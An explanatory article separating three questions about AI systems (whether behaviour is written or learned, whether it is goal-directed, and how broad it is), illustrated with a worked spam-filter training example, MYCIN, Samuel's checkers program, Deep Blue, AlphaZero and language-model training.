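# Learning Systems, Fixed Programs and Goal-Directed Agency: What Separates Narrow AI from Artificial General Intelligence

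## Three separate questions about an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as translating a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) states that until very recently, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, refers to a system with broad competence, and researchers define it in several competing ways.

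Disputes about how far apart narrow AI and artificial general intelligence are tend to bring in other matters. Someone objects that a chess computer only follows its programming, and someone else replies that a newer one taught itself the game and therefore wants to win. The first remark is about where the machine's behaviour came from and the second is about whether it has a goal, but neither is about the breadth of what it can do. Keeping these three questions separate requires a few technical terms.

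### Programs, models and agents

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The software in a ticket machine, for example, adds up the fares, subtracts the coins and returns the difference. It is a fixed program, meaning that people wrote its decision rules and the rules stay the same whatever data it processes, so somebody has to edit it when fares go up.

A learned model is software too, but its behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set by an automatic procedure rather than by a programmer. For the face recognition that unlocks a phone, the procedure adjusted the weights until the software could tell faces apart, so no engineer had to write a rule for the shape of the owner's nose. A simple junk-mail filter might have one weight per word. A large positive weight on "prize" makes the filter more likely to treat a message as junk, and a negative weight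 on a colleague's name makes it less likely. In a neural network, the type of model behind current general-purpose systems, the weights set the strength of the connections between many small calculating units arranged in layers.

Training changes the weights to improve a score, called the training objective. For the junk-mail filter, the score could be the share of messages that the filter classifies the same way as the people who labelled them. The training procedure compares the filter's classifications with the labels, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors, and repeats this many times.

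Many models are frozen, meaning that they stop changing once people start to use them. For example, a translation app that works offline will keep making the same mistake, however often a traveller notices it, until the manufacturer sends an update. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep refining their systems after release, often with further training. A product can therefore improve from one version to the next even though the model inside each version learns nothing while in use.

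A language model is trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. A keyboard that suggests the next word of a text message contains a small language model, and ChatGPT is built around much larger ones. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A statement that is true of the system can be false of the model inside it.

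Stanford HAI's glossary *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (Manning, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as learning sequences of actions that bring the highest total reward, without explicit examples of good technique. A person who picks up an unfamiliar video game by pressing buttons and watching the score learns in roughly this way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), presents the problem as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. That map is a policy. In the simplest case, it is a function π that takes an observation *o* and returns an action *a* = π(*o*). "If the sky is grey, take an umbrella" is a policy. People can write a policy or training can produce one, and someone who sees only the resulting action cannot tell which.

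An agent is a system that observes, acts and observes again in pursuit of an outcome. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets a chair leg turns, checks what is in front of it, and carries on until it has covered the floor. This is only a working definition, because the field has no standard one, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI emphasises that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions, and the choice among them affects which systems count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) include anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, so a thermostat qualifies. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period without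 anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A thermostat does not meet that requirement, and perhaps no fixed program does.

A language model becomes an agent with the help of a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding). If a user asks for a train to Leeds, a model on its own produces one reply from what it learned in training. Inside a harness, the same model can open the timetable, read that the 9.15 is cancelled and look for another connection.

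### Origin, goals and breadth

With these words in place, three questions can be put to any system.

The question of origin is whether people wrote the system's behaviour or training produced it. Real systems mix the two. Stanford HAI notes that people typically write algorithms for only a few parts of an AI system, such as the learning method or the calculation of reward, while much of the behaviour emerges from data or experience. The most useful part to examine is the one that selects the output.

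One question is whether the system pursues a goal. As a working definition, a system is goal-directed if an outcome explains what it does and its actions change when the route to that outcome changes. A satellite navigation device qualifies because it works out a new route after a missed turning, which a printed sheet of directions cannot do. Philosophers disagree over whether a goal requires more than this, such as beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require human-like mental states for agency in AI, and give the example of a robot that crosses a room successfully without anything like a person's beliefs about the room. A trained system does not necessarily pursue its training objective as a goal. The junk-mail filter was trained to agree with human labels, but in use it sorts each message and does nothing further to secure anyone's agreement.

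One question is whether a system's competence is narrow or general, which is separate from how strong it is. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a grid by Morris and colleagues that classifies systems by performance and generality. The game-playing systems Deep Blue and AlphaGo are classed as narrow even though their performance is rated "virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Calculator software is also classed as narrow, in a row for things that are not AI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* suggests a practical sign of narrowness, which is that after a small change in context or specification, somebody usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system to restore its performance.

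### Eight systems compared

The table applies the three questions to eight systems, including MYCIN, Deep Blue and AlphaZero. MYCIN was a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, using several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists. Deep Blue was IBM's chess machine, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. "Disputed" marks an entry on which informed people disagree even if they accept the working sense of a goal above. Someone who thinks only minds have goals would contest every "yes" in the goal column.

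| System | Written or learned? | Does it pursue a goal? | Narrow or general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | Written | No | Narrow |
| Thermostat | Written, or built into the hardware | Disputed | Narrow |
| Spam filter (trained) | Learned | No | Narrow |
| MYCIN | Written | Disputed | Narrow |
| Deep Blue | Mostly written | Yes, to win at chess | Narrow |
| AlphaZero | Learned, with a written search | Yes, to win the game it is playing | Narrow (disputed) |
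| Language model answering one question | Learned | Disputed | Broad; whether it is general is disputed |
| Language model run as an agent | Learned, inside a written harness | Disputed | Broad; whether it is general is disputed |

The thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and if someone opens a window it leaves the heating on for longer, which looks like adapting to reach a goal. But if the boiler breaks down, it has no other way to warm the room and does not search for one. Whether it counts as goal-directed therefore depends on how much flexibility a goal requires. MYCIN is also hard to classify, because it chose its own questions but only gave advice. It worked backwards from possible conclusions to the facts it needed, and each answer from the doctor affected what it asked next. It is debatable whether choosing questions in this way counts as pursuing an outcome.

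People designed Deep Blue's search and its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, but data also shaped some of its choices. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, list a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success, along with special-purpose chips, massively parallel search and the complexity of the evaluation function. The bonus a move received depended partly on how often grandmasters had played it. AlphaZero also combines written and learned parts, but it relies more on learning. A written procedure searches ahead, and a learned network judges the positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played. This difference gives an idea of how much the network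 contributes.

Sources disagree about whether AlphaZero is general because they use the word in two senses. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to be both general and strong, because one architecture mastered three games. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as narrow because it cannot transfer a skill from one field to another. The second sense fits the plain definition of narrow AI better, because the three board games are very similar tasks and DeepMind trained a separate set of weights for each.

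A language model that answers one question arguably has no goal, because it produces a single reply and gets no feedback on what the reply brought about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless gave ChatGPT-3.5, answering alone, a 3 on their 0-to-5 scale of goal complexity, because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. They gave AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, only a 2. Yet at level 3 an agent breaks a complex goal into subgoals, and they concede that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning to do this when goals were complex enough. The rating seems to reflect the difficulty of users' requests more than any pursuit of an outcome. Newer models are harder to classify, because many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model solves a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds and drowns it. The model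 changes course slightly within its answer, considering and rejecting a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

When a language model runs as an agent, it visibly changes its plan, as in the example of the cancelled train. People dispute whether it has the goal or is acting out one that it picked up by imitating human writing.

On breadth, Morris and colleagues placed the language models of about 2024 at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 against a list of human cognitive abilities and concluded that many core ones were missing. The two assessments use different definitions of AGI, and both predate the models of 2026.

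The rows give some reason to think that the three questions are separate. Deep Blue and AlphaZero get the same answer on goals but different answers on origin. The spam filter is learned and has no goal, so a system can have either property without the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings similarly suggest that goals and breadth are separate. A Waymo driverless car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, received the same level of goal complexity (4) but different levels of generality (2 and 3). Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 received the same generality but different goal complexity. These ratings are two authors' judgements about four systems, all of which involve learning, so they don't show whether origin is separate from goals or breadth.

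No row shows a broadly competent system that was written rather than learned. The grid by Morris and colleagues is little help either, because its example of something general that is not AI is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do the tasks. The gap may be an accident of engineering history, or breadth may in practice depend on learning. Even if it does, whether a system learns and how broad its competence is are different questions with related answers.

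### Two common inferences

Much popular argument moves from one column of the table to another by one of two short inferences.

Stanford HAI cautions that calling an AI system autonomous does not mean that it has its own aims. A hospital delivery robot, for example, is autonomous because it finds its own way through busy corridors, to a destination that someone else specified. The technical vocabulary nevertheless makes it easy to believe that a system that learns by itself has goals of its own. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) lists "self-learning" among AlphaZero's main characteristics. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig, who hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. In ordinary speech an autonomous being governs itself, which can easily be taken to mean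 that it has its own aims. People may also reason that if nobody wrote a system's behaviour, any goal visible in that behaviour must come from the system itself. Stanford HAI's caution is only about what "autonomous" means, so it remains an open question whether learning can also produce goals that nobody specified.

People who say "It is only a program, so it cannot have goals" reason that a program does what its instructions specify, that carrying out instructions is not pursuing anything, and that any goals involved belong to the programmers. This seems right for the tax calculator. Deep Blue is a harder case, because its builders wrote a method for finding moves, not the moves that beat Kasparov. A defender can answer that the builders wanted to win and the machine merely calculated. The argument's scope also depends on what "program" means. If it means fixed programs, the argument does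 not apply to the learned models in the table. If it means any software, the argument applies to nearly every row.

Both inferences apply to AlphaZero, because it is a program that learned by playing itself. They lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has goals of its own, so at least one of them is wrong, unless "goal" means something different in each.

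## The same task done by written rules and by learning

A junk-mail filter is small enough to build twice, once from written rules and once by training. Both versions below check only whether a message contains the word "free" and whether the sender is in the user's address book.

### A spam filter made of rules

The written version needs three rules, which the program tries in order:

1. If the sender is known, deliver the message.
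2. If the message contains "free", mark it as spam.
3. Otherwise, deliver the message.

"Claim your free prize" from a stranger goes to the junk folder, while a friend's "Are you free on Friday?" reaches the inbox. But a spammer can get past the filter by writing "Claim your fr3e prize", because rule 2 matches only an exact string of letters. The filter will deliver every copy until somebody writes a rule for the new spelling. It also junks legitimate messages, such as "Are you free for lunch?" from a new colleague who isn't in the address book. The programmer could add an exception for "lunch", but then spammers could use that word to get through.

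In *How artificial intelligence works*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Boucher (2019) describes this as the general difficulty with written rules. They work well where conditions are strict and change little, as in calculating tax, but a complex, changing problem needs so many rules and exceptions that the system soon becomes unwieldy.

### The same filter with learned weights

The learned version is a logistic model, which adds up the evidence in a message and converts the total into a probability. Let x₁ be 1 if the message contains "free" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be 1 if the sender is known and 0 otherwise. The model has a weight for each feature, w₁ and w₂, and a bias *b*, which is a starting score that applies to every message. It calculates a score *z* and then a probability of spam *p*:

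z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a higher score gives a higher probability. The filter marks a message as spam if *p* is above 0.5.

The training data consist of two messages. Message A contains "free" and comes from a stranger, so its features are (1,0), and a person has labelled it spam (y = 1). Message B contains "free" and comes from a known sender, so its features are (1,1), and its label is not spam (y = 0). For each message in turn, the training procedure calculates *p* and then updates the three numbers:

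new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

new b = b + η(y − p)

The error, y − p, is the gap between the label and the prediction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step and is 1 in this example. Because the formula multiplies the error by xᵢ, a weight changes only when the message has the corresponding feature.

All three numbers start at zero, so the model gives message A a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50. The error is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so w₁ and *b* rise to 0.50. The weight w₂ stays at zero because the sender of A is unknown. Message B then scores 0.50 + 0 + 0.50 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. But B is not spam, so the error is −0.73 and all three numbers fall by that amount. The table continues the calculation for three passes over the two messages.

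| Step | Message | Predicted p | Error (y − p) | New w₁ ("free") | New w₂ (known sender) | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 3 | A | 0.39 | +0.61 | 0.38 | −0.73 | 0.38 |
| 4 | B | 0.51 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −1.24 | −0.13 |
| 5 | A | 0.44 | +0.56 | 0.44 | −1.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | B | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.03 | −1.65 | 0.03 |

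With the final numbers, the filter gives A a spam probability of about 0.51 and B about 0.17, so it classifies both correctly, though A only barely. The weight on "free" is near zero because both messages contain the word, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The filter relies almost entirely on the weight on a known sender.

The update formula comes from the slope of the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A standard loss is −ln(p) for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for any other. It is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability and very large when that probability is near zero. Its slope with respect to wᵢ is (p − y)xᵢ, and subtracting η times that slope from the weight gives the formula above. This method is called gradient descent. Boucher compares it to a hiker who can see only one metre in each direction and keeps stepping the steepest way down. The hiker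 may get stuck in a hollow high on the mountain. Training a neural network carries a similar risk, but training a logistic model does not, because its loss has no such hollows.

The trained filter still has a serious fault. A message from a stranger that doesn't contain "free", such as a hospital appointment, has the features (0,0) and gets a spam probability of 0.51, so it goes to junk. Neither training message had these features. The filter can be repaired by adding a third example, message C, with features (0,0) and the label "not spam", and continuing to train on all three. After one more pass, the filter gets C right but gets A wrong, with a probability of 0.45. After two further passes, it classifies all three correctly, with probabilities of about 0.52 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.33 for C.

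The learned filter now classifies every combination of the two features as the three written rules do, so the two differ only in how they were made. It also misses "fr3e", because the person who chose its features gave it no way to register that spelling. A filter with one weight per word can learn a positive weight for that spelling once users have marked a few messages containing it as spam, without anyone writing a rule for it.

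### MYCIN and the cost of collecting rules

Two features are easy to manage by hand, but diagnosing an infection takes far more. MYCIN, the Stanford medical program, is among the best-documented attempts to do it with written rules. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists to problems in their field. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports that the original version had 200 rules, and an editor's note puts the number at almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an organism's identity is uncertain and it is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is "gram-negative" (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses the expert's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

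MYCIN worked backwards from conclusions to facts, a method called backward chaining. Every consultation began with a single goal rule: if there is an organism that requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. The program then looked up the rules that could establish whether an organism required treatment. One of them stated that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. To apply it, MYCIN had to determine whether the organism was significant, for which it had five more rules, including one that treated an organism from a normally sterile part of the body as probably significant. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for that information.

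The answer then counted for or against each rule along the chain. If a rule's first condition was false, MYCIN dropped the rule without asking about its other conditions.

When several rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors. Two positive factors *c* and *d* gave c + d(1 − c), so 0.8 and 0.5 together gave 0.9. MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's account, gives the example of two rules that each point to *Streptococcus* with a strength of 0.1. Their combined strength is 0.19, so MYCIN would disregard it.

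MYCIN performed well on the task it was built for. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and each prescribed treatment. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a computer program had produced some of them. The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

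The best of the five specialists scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. With ten cases, that gap is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, but it supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task. The task was narrower than a doctor's job, because people had already examined the patients and written the summaries.

Building the collection of rules was slow. Davis, in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, says that assembling one by hand may take several person-years. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the team's account, describes the cycle. A "knowledge engineer", who understood the program, added or changed rules as an expert instructed, reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and discussed any problems with the expert. The expert then tried new cases until something went wrong, and they started again.

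Part of the difficulty was that experts explain their work to outsiders in words too loose for a program. The team had also hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the rest, but some experts needed to see similar rules before choosing a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would use the new rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls acquiring knowledge "the critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) suggests that the problem goes deeper, because experts seem to know things that nobody can put into rules.

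MYCIN's developers ended work on its infectious-disease rules in 1978 without testing the program on hospital wards. Other expert systems did go into use, including XCON, which chose components for computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to American Scientist. Written rules could therefore be worth their cost where the problem was well defined.

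### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted to avoid having to spell out every detail of a program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

His program chose moves by looking ahead, using a procedure called minimax. It worked out the positions that could follow from each available move, scored them and assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move leads to a position worth +10 or −20, depending on the reply, and another leads to +3 or +7. The program chooses the second move, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −20.

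The scores came from a formula much like the spam filter's, a weighted sum of features of the board. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and found the weights itself. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept its own fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha failed three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula, in case it was stuck where small changes could no longer improve it, as can happen in gradient descent.

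In the spam filter, the error is the difference between a prediction and a label that a person supplied. Samuel's checkers program calculated its error without human labels, by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it obtained a move later by looking ahead. It used the later score as the target, on the assumption that a score based on a longer search is more reliable. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these errors and set the weights accordingly.

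Over the first seven games, Alpha's play was extremely poor. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games people described it as a better-than-average player. But it never learned to open a game conventionally, and it still couldn't win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Bad moves by an opponent also misled it, because they made its position look better than it had been. Samuel's 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports a much stronger program that still could not beat checkers masters.

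Samuel kept one feature out of the program's control, the balance of pieces, which told the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to lose its pieces, and would have become better and better at doing so. He also points out that without this fixed feature, the program could have reduced its errors by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its predictions would then have been perfectly consistent and useless for choosing a move. (Samuel later argued with the mathematician Norbert Wiener about whether a machine of this kind goes beyond its programmer's instructions.)

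### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue and AlphaZero, the two chess systems in the previous section's table, both follow Samuel's general plan of searching ahead and scoring the resulting positions. They differ mainly in where the scores come from.

IBM's team built Deep Blue's evaluation function largely by hand. The function added up values for features of the position, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file. Deep Blue's chips could recognise roughly 8,000 patterns, according to Campbell and colleagues, and people set most of the patterns' values. The machine's speed made up for the function's limits and was the main reason it beat Kasparov, according to American Scientist.

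AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network whose weights were random. Given a position, the network produces two things: a probability *p(a)* for each legal move *a*, and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A written search procedure uses both to explore promising lines of play, and it ends with its own set of move probabilities, *s(a)*, which are usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays complete games against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, where *r* is the actual result of the game:

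loss = (r − v)² − Σ s(a) ln p(a)

The loss also includes a small penalty for large weights. The squared term pushes the network's estimate towards the real result. The remaining term is the spam filter's loss extended from two options to many, and it pushes the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the network. According to American Scientist, training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

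A program can make surprising moves without learning, although people often cite AlphaZero's as evidence of what learning adds. As the previous section noted, Deep Blue's builders wrote a method for finding moves rather than the moves themselves, apart from a library of openings. Samuel likewise found that his program played "a fairly interesting game" before he added any learning. Learning changed how AlphaZero evaluated positions at the end of its search, so that the evaluation no longer depended on what chess experts could put into a formula.

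### How the approaches compare

Boucher writes that any intelligence in a rule-based system comes directly from the human expertise encoded in it. Training reduces the human role but doesn't remove it, because engineers still decide how to represent the problem, which data to use, how large the network should be and how fast it should learn. In the spam filter, a person chose the features and labelled the messages, and Samuel wrote the list of features and the rule that pieces are valuable. People therefore specify the task and the conditions of learning, while the data determine most of the model's details.

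Neither approach reliably handles cases that its designers didn't foresee. MYCIN coped well with missing information, since it skipped any rule whose conditions it couldn't establish and used the others. But *Major Lessons from This Work* recounts that when the computer scientist John McCarthy told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, it accepted the answer because no rule excluded it. A learned model's main advantage over a list of rules is that it can often handle a case nobody anticipated if the case resembles its training data. On less familiar inputs it still produces an answer, which may be wrong. American Scientist describes how a few pieces of masking tape on a stop sign can cause an image-recognition network to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

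Written rules are usually easier to understand. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see how the program had reached a conclusion. The explanation for a neural network's output is spread over thousands of weights or more. Size also matters, since the spam filter's three learned numbers are easier to take in than MYCIN's 500 rules. MYCIN's explanations were also limited because its rules often left out the medical reasons behind them. When the team tried to use the rules for teaching, students found them hard to understand and remember.

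Programmers correct a fixed program by finding and editing the faulty rule. A learned model has no such rule to edit, so developers usually add examples and train it again, as with message C. Either repair can cause new errors. The spam filter temporarily misclassified message A after it had learned about C, and MYCIN's engineers reran old cases because a new rule could make a previously correct diagnosis wrong.

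The typical causes of failure differ more clearly. Rule-based systems tend to fail because a rule is missing or two rules interact unexpectedly, whereas learned models tend to fail because they rely on a pattern that held in the training data but doesn't hold elsewhere. After its first three passes, the spam filter had in effect learned that strangers send spam, which was true of the only two messages it had seen. Boucher adds that a network with too little data may memorise its examples without learning anything general. Someone reading the program can often spot a missing rule, but a misleading pattern may show up only when the model is given a case that the pattern doesn't fit.

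### How a language model is trained

Translation was one of the tasks for which written rules failed. According to Boucher, researchers could not write rule sets large enough to translate between languages, and leading translation tools came to rely on neural networks trained on translated texts. Today's language models extend this approach to nearly every kind of text, and their basic training uses the same sort of update as the spam filter's.

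A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a score zᵢ to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

With only two options, one of which has a fixed score of zero, this reduces to the spam filter's formula. Suppose that a poorly trained model is given "The kettle is" and has only three possible continuations, to which it assigns probabilities of 0.2 for "boiling", 0.5 for "blue" and 0.3 for "asleep". The training text continues with "boiling", so the target is 1 for that word and 0 for the others. As in the spam filter, each error is the target minus the prediction, which gives +0.8 for "boiling", −0.5 for "blue" and −0.3 for "asleep". Training moves each score in the direction of its error.

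A language model is harder to train because its scores depend on billions of weights in many layers. Backpropagation, which Boucher describes as passing the error backwards through the network, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training procedure then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice, it averages over many passages of text at once and adapts the step size for each weight, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label.

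Developers then train the model further. They may train it on good answers to questions, using the same next-token update. They may also have the model write several answers and score each one using a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In the simplest version, the procedure multiplies the update for each answer by that answer's score minus the average, so tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers become less probable. The model's weights are normally frozen after release.

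### Systems that combine the two

Many current systems combine learned models with written code. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, divides the work much as Samuel did. Volunteers have written hundreds of human-readable tests for suspicious features of a message, and a training procedure has used large collections of labelled mail to set the number of points for many of those tests. By default, the program marks a message as spam if its points add up to 5 or more.

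The chess program Stockfish now combines a written search with a learned evaluation. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020 and later removed the handwritten evaluation function, but they kept the fast search that had made older versions strong. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 to solve geometry problems, uses learning differently. A language model suggests a point or line to add to the diagram, and a written program deduces everything that follows from it by fixed rules. If that doesn't prove the result, the language model suggests something else. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof invalid, because every step of the proof comes from the written rules.

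Agents built on language models also combine learning with written rules. When the model needs to multiply two large numbers, it can write a request for a calculator in an agreed format. Code in the harness recognises the request, runs the calculation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Other written code can limit what the model does, for example by refusing any payment above £100 unless a person approves it. This limit holds however the model was trained, as long as every payment goes through that code, but it doesn't prevent unwise purchases of £100 or less.

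Language models can also write programs. Someone could ask a model for a spam filter and receive the three rules from the start of this section. These would be as easy to read and edit as rules written by a person, and they would also miss "fr3e". But they would not exactly fit the definition of a fixed program, because a learned model wrote them.

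## What "self-learning" means

The term "self-learning" is vague unless the writer specifies which part of the work people no longer do. People call AlphaZero self-learning because it had no human games to copy, but advertisers also use the term for thermostats and for chatbots that remember what a customer likes. AlphaZero's weights changed during training and stayed fixed when it played Stockfish. A chatbot can remember a customer's name without any change to its weights.

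### Four questions about learning

"Self-learning" can mean different things depending on who supplies the data, who sets the training objective, when the weights change, and whether the system can alter its own learning procedure, the method that turns data into new weights. For the spam filter in the previous section, people supplied and labelled the messages, chose the loss, and finished training before anyone used the filter. The formula for updating the weights stayed the same throughout.

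Training on raw text needs no labels, but people wrote the text, and developers select it and choose next-token prediction as the objective. In reinforcement learning, the system trains on data from its own attempts, but engineers still write the reward, such as a point for every metre a robot walks.

In self-play, the system also provides its own opponent. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) compares two of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after 40 days of self-play no person or earlier program could match it. People still supplied the rules of Go and the objective of winning. Self-play from scratch becomes impractical when there is too much to explore. For that reason, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, began with 65,000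 human games. At first it could play only on maps it had learned.

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. In continual learning, by contrast, training continues while the system is in use. A spam filter that updates its weights whenever a user clicks "report spam" does this on a small scale.

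| Method | Who supplies the data? | Who sets the objective? | When do the weights change? | Can it alter its learning procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | People, who also label it | People | Before use | No |
| Predicting raw text | People, who wrote the text | People | Before use | No |
| Reinforcement learning | The system, by acting in an environment that people chose | People, through the reward | Usually before use | No |
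| Self-play | The system, by playing itself under written rules | People, through the rules for winning | Before use | No |
| Examples in the prompt | The user | The user, by showing what a good answer looks like | Never | No |
| Continual learning | Users or the surroundings, as events happen | People | During use | Usually not |

Self-play best fits the term "self-learning" if the term is about data. For the objective and the learning procedure, the answers are the same as for a spam filter. None of the four questions is about whether the finished system pursues a goal.

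### Frozen models and learning from the prompt

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, describes language models as "largely static" after release. Developers have practical reasons for keeping them that way. They test a model before release, and the results may no longer hold if its weights change afterwards. Many customers share one set of weights, so what the model learns from one could mislead the others or reveal private information. Some users would also deliberately teach it bad behaviour. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages.

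Outsiders can't easily tell whether any widely used frontier model now updates its weights while in use, because companies don't publish everything about how their products work. The experiments described below aren't examples, because they either changed the weights of research or openly available models, or left a commercial model frozen and changed the code around it. Where their terms allow it, companies train later versions on customers' conversations, but this doesn't count as a model updating its weights in use.

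A frozen model can still behave differently from one conversation to the next, because its output depends on two things:

p(next token) = f(prompt, W)

Here W stands for the weights. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities even when W stays the same. Suppose a shop's prompt lists "Where is my parcel?" with the answer "delivery" and "The zip broke" with the answer "returns", and then adds "You charged me twice". The model will probably answer "payments", although nobody trained it on the shop's departments. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention makes this possible. For each new token, it compares the current position with the earlier text and draws most heavily on the parts it scores as most relevant. Training produced the weights used in these comparisons, so the ability to use examples is learned, even though the examples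 in the prompt do not change W.

A memory feature works the same way. The harness saves a line such as "The customer is vegetarian" to a file and adds it to the prompt the following week, and the model stops suggesting chicken. If someone deletes the line, the model starts suggesting chicken again. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. When the notes no longer fit, other software has to choose which ones to include, and those it leaves out have no effect.

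### Catastrophic forgetting

Further training could make a lesson permanent, but it can also erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened briefly to the spam filter in the previous section, when learning about a hospital appointment made it misclassify message A, the stranger's offer of a free prize. It can happen again if the finished filter keeps learning in use. Suppose the user marks another appointment message as not spam. The update lowers the bias, which is added to every message's score, from −0.69 to −1.02. With a weight of 0.77 on "free", message A now scores 0.77 − 1.02 = −0.25, which gives a spam probability of 0.44, so the prize offer goes to the inbox.

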